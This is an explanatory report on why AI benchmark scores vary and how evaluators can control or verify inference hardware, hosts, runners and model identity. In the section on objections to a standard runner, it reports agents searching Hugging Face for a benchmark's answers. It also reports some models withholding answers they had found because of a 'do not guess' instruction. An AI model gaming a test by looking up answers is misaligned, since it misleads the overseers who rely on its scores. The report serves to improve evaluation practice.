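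The other two models' templates contain no date, so a test on those models alone would not have revealed the problem. Any other prompt text that changes, such as a file path or a random session number, could have the same effect. A simple precaution is to save the exact tokens each model receives and compare them before comparing the answers.

### Chips from different makers

In principle, ReproFuse's rules apply to any chip that follows IEEE 754, but Cooper and colleagues tested them only on Nvidia GPUs. Another maker's compiler might combine or reorder the operations differently.

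Models also use operations other than multiplication and addition, such as exponentials in attention and square roots in normalisation. IEEE 754 does not standardise how chips calculate exponentials, and Cankaya found that Nvidia's fast built-in versions of such functions can differ slightly from the correctly rounded result. Two makers' chips could therefore produce different results even if they added every number in the same order. vLLM supports AMD and Intel chips, but its batch-invariant mode only keeps each machine's answers the same under different loads, so it does not remove differences between chips.

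Another approach is to imitate one maker's GPU on a different machine. Hawkeye, a program by Badash and colleagues, imitates tensor cores on an ordinary processor. It covers only matrix multiplication, on three generations of Nvidia GPU, and the user has to know which GPU did the original calculation.

Hawkeye is also slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds, depending on the GPU and number format. At that rate, the multiplications for a model with 8 billion parameters would take about six seconds per token, or around three hours for a 2,000-token answer.

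Cankaya extended this approach to a complete pass through Qwen3-4B, including attention. The program reproduces the GPU's exponentials exactly by looking them up in a 4 GB table of every possible result. In tests of single layers, every intermediate number matched those from the A100, L40, L40S and H100. The program does not yet cover AMD's chips or mixture-of-experts models, and it can fail on short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's library sometimes uses GPU kernels that the program does not imitate.

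Badash and colleagues and Cankaya built these programs for auditors, who need to check only a small sample of someone else's calculations. If 0.1% of a company's records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A whole benchmark would take far too long to run this way. Imitation also only lets a processor work out what a particular GPU would have produced, so the GPUs still differ as much as before.

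### Repeatable is not the same as accurate

Identical output helps evaluators find faults. If a deterministic system gives a different answer to the same prompt today than it did yesterday, something in the environment must have changed, and the evaluator can look for the change without running the test hundreds of times.

But a repeatable answer is only one of many that a model could give, and the resulting score may be far from the model's average. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in every A100 configuration with FP32 and greedy decoding, but averaged about 55% over 64 sampled runs in BF16. Some of that gap may come from greedy decoding itself, but it could not be detected from the identical scores alone.

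Determinism also does not make comparisons between models less noisy. Rewording a prompt slightly or retraining a model produces a new set of answers, which may score higher or lower than the last by chance. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars when resources allow, and suggest FP32 when only a single greedy run is possible.

An evaluator can get both repeatability and a good average by sampling with a published list of random seeds on a deterministic engine. Anyone with the same GPU and software could then reproduce every run as well as the average. However, the same budget would cover fewer runs. If determinism reduces throughput by 30%, the evaluator gets 30% fewer runs, which makes the standard error of the average about 20% larger.

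A deterministic engine also repeats its mistakes. *Vosti* gives the extreme example of an engine that returns the same meaningless token every time, so its output is deterministic but wrong. Less obvious faults, such as an outdated chat template or an output limit that cuts off long answers, would lower the score by the same amount in every run.

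## What can an outside runner fix in an AI evaluation, and what stays beyond it?

Only the operator of the inference engine can make inference deterministic, and an outside evaluator often isn't the operator. So how much of the environment the evaluator can hold constant depends mostly on whether it has the model's weights.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose an independent evaluator uses the Harbor runner to test a closed model on gcode-to-text, a Terminal-Bench task. Terminal-Bench's developers built Harbor after people began using the benchmark in unexpected ways.

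1. The evaluator downloads the task folder, including its settings file. The benchmark's maintainers control everything in it.
2. Harbor asks a sandbox company for a container with the processor cores, memory and storage in the settings file. The evaluator chooses the company, and the company chooses the physical machine.
3. The container downloads the software it needs. Harbor can then tighten the network rules so that the agent can't search the web for answers. The evaluator can enforce the rules, but has no say over what the permitted sites contain.
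4. The agent program sends the instruction to the model's host. The evaluator chooses the program, its version and its settings.
5. The host passes the request to one of its servers, which processes it alongside other customers' requests and returns a reply. The host controls this whole step. The evaluator sees only the text and how long it took.
6. The agent program runs the model's commands in the container and sends back the output. Steps 5 and 6 may repeat dozens of times, and the time limit covers both.
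7. The tests check the finished work, and Harbor saves the score and the logs. The evaluator controls this step, though it relies on the maintainers' tests.

If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the model on its own or rented servers and take over the fifth step. The table compares the two cases.

| Layer | Open weights, run by the evaluator | Closed model, reached through an API |
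|---|---|---|
| Task container | Fixed: the evaluator saves one image and reuses it | Fixed, for the same reason |
| Processor and memory | Fixed: the evaluator sets the limits and can reserve one type of machine | Fixed, for the same reason |
| Network | Fixed: the evaluator can block outside sites and reach the model over a private connection | Measurable only: the evaluator can restrict the agent's access and log delays, but can't control the route to the API |
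| Agent software | Fixed: the evaluator installs one version and turns off updates | Fixed, for the same reason |
| Inference engine | Fixed: the evaluator chooses the version and settings | Out of reach: the host chooses the engine and can change it without notice |
| GPU | Fixed: the evaluator chooses the type and number | Out of reach: the host may spread requests over several kinds of chip |
| Model weights | Fixed: a checksum, a short code computed from the files, shows whether they are the official ones | Measurable only: statistical tests can detect a change in the output, but nobody outside can inspect the files |
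| Host load | Fixed: nobody else uses the servers, so the evaluator can control the batches | Measurable only: slow replies suggest a busy host but don't reveal the batch size |

An open model served by a hosting company falls between the two cases. The evaluator can't choose the engine or the GPU, but can compare the host's output with output from the official weights.

A layer that the runner holds constant can still be set up incorrectly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are particularly at risk of serving it in a degraded state, for example with a faulty chat template. Self-hosting gives them control of the inference engine, but they may have less experience with the model than a good commercial host.

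### What existing runners hold constant

Harbor standardises the task format and the way an agent program connects to a task, but the sandbox is interchangeable. Harbor's *Motivation* lists eight supported cloud providers, and users can also run the containers on their own computers. With a cloud sandbox and a model behind an API, the user's computer mostly waits, so it can manage many attempts at once, such as the 32 in an example from Harbor's documentation.

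This flexibility means that two Harbor scores can come from different processors, networks and hosts. Tensorlake, which rents out sandboxes, warns that sandboxes with too few resources fail with build timeouts or out-of-memory errors. Some differences between providers could therefore show up as failed tasks. Not every provider can run the current benchmark, because some tasks in version 4.0 need a GPU. Terminal-Bench's own experiments ran on a provider called Modal.

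Using a common runner also doesn't guarantee that the tester is independent. Harbor instructed Terminal-Bench 2.0 entrants to run the benchmark themselves and submit their results to a public collection of logs. Outsiders can read those logs, which makes some kinds of cheating easier to catch, but the logs don't show how many other runs an entrant made. Uploads to Harbor's own site are private by default. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an entrant who submits only the best of five will, on average, report a score about 1.7 points too high.

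The maintainers have also run leaderboard experiments. Terminal-Bench acknowledges grants for these from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute, so some of the companies whose models it ranks help pay for the tests. This is less of a problem when the tasks and logs are public, but the maintainers still depend partly on those companies for funding.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a runner whose operators do the testing. The runner covers nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Any agent program can be tested if it has a single function that accepts a task and returns an answer. The runner starts hundreds of virtual machines on Microsoft Azure, keeps the agent's software separate from the benchmark's, and records the model calls and their cost. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 attempts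 with nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 per attempt.

This fills a gap, because earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same agent program on only two of the nine benchmarks. The runner still cannot control the hosts. Kapoor and colleagues found that some hosts swapped a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name, and that services such as OpenRouter could, by default, send requests for one model to versions with different quantisation. During the tests, OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models' APIs, which broke several agent programs.

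Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, leaves more of the set-up to the evaluator. A task can specify a sandbox, often a Docker container, and a configuration file sets the container's software, resources and network access. Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox and runs the agent's commands inside it. It provides a common way to query models, handle errors and keep logs, but evaluators choose the limits and the host. Two Inspect scores may therefore come from less similar set-ups than two scores from one version of Terminal-Bench.

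### When a government runs the weights

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used Inspect to evaluate the open model DeepSeek V4. CAISI served the weights itself on cloud H200 and B200 GPUs instead of using a hosting company's API. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for the system prompt, sampling settings, context length and output limit, and used the maximum thinking setting.

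For the agentic tests, CAISI used a basic agent program that comes with Inspect. CAISI limited the agents to 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two other benchmarks. Because the budget was in tokens, a slow server would not use it up.

CAISI then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in the set-up. This is a sensible check, since a badly wrong chat template or output limit would probably lower the score. But GPQA-Diamond doesn't involve tools, so the check could miss faulty tool calls, which Artificial Analysis found at some hosts and which could lower the agentic scores. Also reproducing a published score on a tool-calling benchmark would catch most of these faults.

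Using two types of GPU probably matters less, since a change of GPU has not clearly shifted average scores in most experiments.

Developers can also submit models to NIST's isolated testbed. NIST (2026) reports that the programme had three tests and results from one model at its launch in July 2026. According to NIST's *FAQs*, any model that fits the programme's API and meets its criteria can enter. In principle, the evaluator then controls the weights and the computer even when a model isn't public. However, developers take part voluntarily, and a company may not want to give anyone a copy of its most valuable model.

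### Reserved servers

A developer that won't share its weights can still set aside servers for an evaluator. Other customers' requests would no longer slow the replies or change the batches. The developer could also agree to keep the engine and chips the same throughout the test, but the evaluator would have to take the developer's word for this.

Reserved servers may also work better than the ones customers use. For example, a test on correctly configured reserved servers would have missed Anthropic's routing bug, so its score would have reflected the model's ability but not the quality of the service customers received.

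### Testing whether an API serves the right model

An evaluator can check a host's output without the host's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same model.

They collect one set from the official weights and the other from the API. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the two texts match. The distance between the sets is then:

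*average match within the reference set + average match within the API set − 2 × average match between the sets*

Suppose answers from the reference match each other at 12 positions on average, answers from the API match each other at 14, and answers from different sets match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is at least 6.

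Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical signature). They used 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer. The test's median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, but that weakness matters little if the evaluator accepts both.

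Repeating the test makes it more likely to detect a change. If each test has a 77.4% chance of detecting a change, three independent tests will all miss it only about 1% of the time. But the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to 14%, so an evaluator who plans to repeat the test should set a stricter threshold for each repetition.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints for four Llama models matched the official weights, using a false-alarm rate of 1%. They flagged 11, when chance alone would have produced fewer than one. Each test cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, by the same distance measure. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today.

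An endpoint can be flagged as different without being less accurate. On HumanEval, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. A host might change the wording of answers without changing whether they are right, so an evaluator who finds a difference still has to run the benchmark to see whether it affects accuracy.

Passing the test also doesn't certify that a service faithfully provides the model it claims to offer, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) includes this caution in its study of shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. In that study, one service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini failed the test on both mathematics and science questions.

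That study was able to use the official API as its reference. An evaluator testing a closed model's official API can compare its answers only with earlier answers from the same API. This comparison can show that something changed between, say, March and June, but not whether either version was the model the developer described.

### Replaying the host's random choices

An evaluator who has the weights can run a stricter check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that sampling is repeatable once the seed is fixed. vLLM, for example, adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An evaluator who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers and should nearly always get the same token.

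The evaluator feeds the host's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, it calculates:

*gap = highest total − total of the token the host chose*

If the trusted copy gives "cat" the highest total, 12.40, and "dog" 12.35, and the host chose "dog", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the host chose a token with a total of 9.10, the gap is 3.30, which probably means something is wrong. When the host chose the trusted copy's top token, the gap is zero. Averaging the gaps over many tokens separates ordinary rounding from a real fault.

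In tests of three models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the host was honest. With false alarms held to 1%, the method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, detecting an 8-bit KV cache took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Checking that many tokens is still cheap, because generating a million costs a few dollars and checking existing text takes less computation than generating it.

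Differences in hardware make small faults harder to find. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted output from both A100s and H200s as normal, they could no longer reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When the hardware was the same, a few thousand tokens were enough to tell them apart. For that model, another inference library differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did, although both libraries nominally ran the same weights at full precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main definition of normal, and they leave the user to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. The method therefore needs an agreed reference before it can find a fault.

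A second version of the method compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers and can detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. The host has to send those numbers with its answers, and they don't show whether the host sampled the tokens correctly.

At temperature 0, an evaluator needs no seed and can check whether the host always chose the most probable token. This makes spot checks possible today, but a dishonest host could serve the proper model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other temperatures. These checks require the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't run them on a closed model. The developer could use them to check its own servers or other companies that host its model.

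### Testing inside sealed hardware

Secure hardware makes it possible to test a closed model without either side having to trust the other. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose that the developer send its encrypted weights to an enclave and the evaluator send its encrypted test. Neither party sees what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signed record that ties it to the weights, code and questions used. An enclave that later serves the model can attach to each reply proof that it came from the tested version.

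Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run models on ordinary processors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy figures in the table are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
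| Four cores, no enclave, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave, 4-bit weights | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mainly because it required a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's abstract gives that ratio as 21.7, but by these prices 21.7 is the ratio for four cores without an enclave.

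Accuracy was 7.5 points lower in the enclave than on the GPU. The enclave probably didn't cause this, since the same 4-bit model scored about as badly outside it. Schnabl and colleagues quantised the model to fit it into the enclave's memory, so securing the test meant testing an altered model. The GPU version also had a different context size.

The prototype is far too slow for agents. At 1.84 tokens per second, it would take about 15 hours to write 100,000 tokens, nearly twice Terminal-Bench's time limit. The GPU would take eight minutes. Some GPUs, including the H100, have their own secure mode, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using it could cut the overhead to about fivefold. They hadn't built such a version, and they noted that secure modes didn't yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

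An enclave also shifts trust to the company that makes the hardware. Running the same test on chips from several makers would strengthen the evidence for the score, but one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the questions. The signature proves only which program ran, so a test with a bad answer key would still produce a wrong score with a valid signature.

### Objections to a standard runner

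Developers may tune their models to a runner that everyone uses, as Intel's compiler was tuned to SPEC's benchmarks. AI agents also sometimes find shortcuts on their own. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Terminal-Bench's maintainers dropped two tasks for version 4.0 because solutions were public.

Restricting network access stops the agent from looking up answers during the test, but it doesn't stop the developer from training on them beforehand. Secret questions address both problems, which is why NIST's programme keeps its data private. But a closed model's host receives every prompt, so the questions are less secret after the first run. Epoch AI notes that even for open models, the developer's own API often has weaker data protection than other hosts, so evaluators may avoid it for private questions.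 Enclaves would solve this if they were fast enough. For now, evaluators have to rely on contracts or replace their questions regularly.

Another objection is that a standard set-up may understate the performance of a model that works best with different software. Epoch AI reports that switching the agent program changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on the same benchmark from using its newer API.

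Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three open-source agent programs on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between programs, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But with so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points. Tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. An agent program that uses far more tokens could do badly under CAISI's token budgets even if it did well without them.

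Standard prompts can cause the same problem. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed it so strictly that they withheld answers they had found. Evaluators also can't get a model's best performance just by raising its settings, since more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

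The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, but let their purpose determine how far they standardise the way models produce those answers. To compare models under equal conditions, an evaluator can use one simple agent program for all of them. To find out what a model can do, it should let each use the software that suits it. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction, but warns that customising the agent program for each model risks tuning it to the test. To reduce that risk, the Network advises making such adjustments on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. An evaluator with enough resources can publish scores from both set-ups, and the gap between them shows how much the standard one lowers each model's score.

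A fault in a shared runner affects every score at once, which seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that one of their agent programs for an airline customer-service benchmark had leaked test data to the models. They discovered the leak only after spending a significant amount on the runs, and had to discard the results. Comparing the scores would not have revealed it, because every model tested with that program had the same advantage.

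A shared fault can also affect models unequally. LiteLLM, a library that many evaluators use to send requests to different hosts, at first didn't support reasoning for GPT-5. Evaluators who relied on it could have understated GPT-5's performance while measuring other models correctly. If several had done so, their results would have seemed to confirm each other.

Defenders of common runners can reply that a repair to one helps everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues fixed many bugs in LiteLLM and helped to fix serious ones in the software that records their logs. Separate runners would each have their own faults, with fewer people looking for them. But this argument works only if people do look. Reading the logs exposed the leak, and running part of the benchmark on unrelated software would catch faults that the logs don't show. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per attempt,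 200 extra attempts would cost about $370.

Reproducing the developer's score is a weaker check than it appears. An evaluator whose first result is lower than the developer's will probably search for errors until the scores match, while one whose first result matches may stop looking. This pulls independent results towards the developer's figures, including any mistakes in them.

### What guidance asks evaluators to disclose

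An evaluator that can't fix a layer can at least record what it knows about it. CAISI published a draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST presents the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The intended readers include third-party evaluators, developers and companies that use AI.

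The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and is specific about what to record:

- the model's version, the host and any known details of how the host serves it
- the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompts, sampling settings, reasoning effort and scoring rules
- the number of attempts at each question
- whether the model's safeguards were on
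- full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the environment, with labels that separate trial runs from final ones

It also recommends that evaluators report the uncertainty of their results and compare a small trial run with published scores before paying for the full test.

This would expose many of the faults that hosts introduce, but "known details" is a broad phrase. The list doesn't name the GPU, the inference engine or the number format, and an evaluator can't report these if the host doesn't disclose them. The Network also leaves agentic evaluations, including sandbox configuration, mainly to other documents. Its list therefore omits memory and time limits, which changed several models' Terminal-Bench scores by more than 5 points.

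SPEC asks people who test processors for much more detail, down to the arrangement of the memory modules. NIST's new testing programme plans to publish each model's dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty, but doesn't list hardware or software among the details it will display. More detailed records take time, and small evaluators may not be able to keep all of them. The Network acknowledges this and leaves open which items small evaluators should prioritise.
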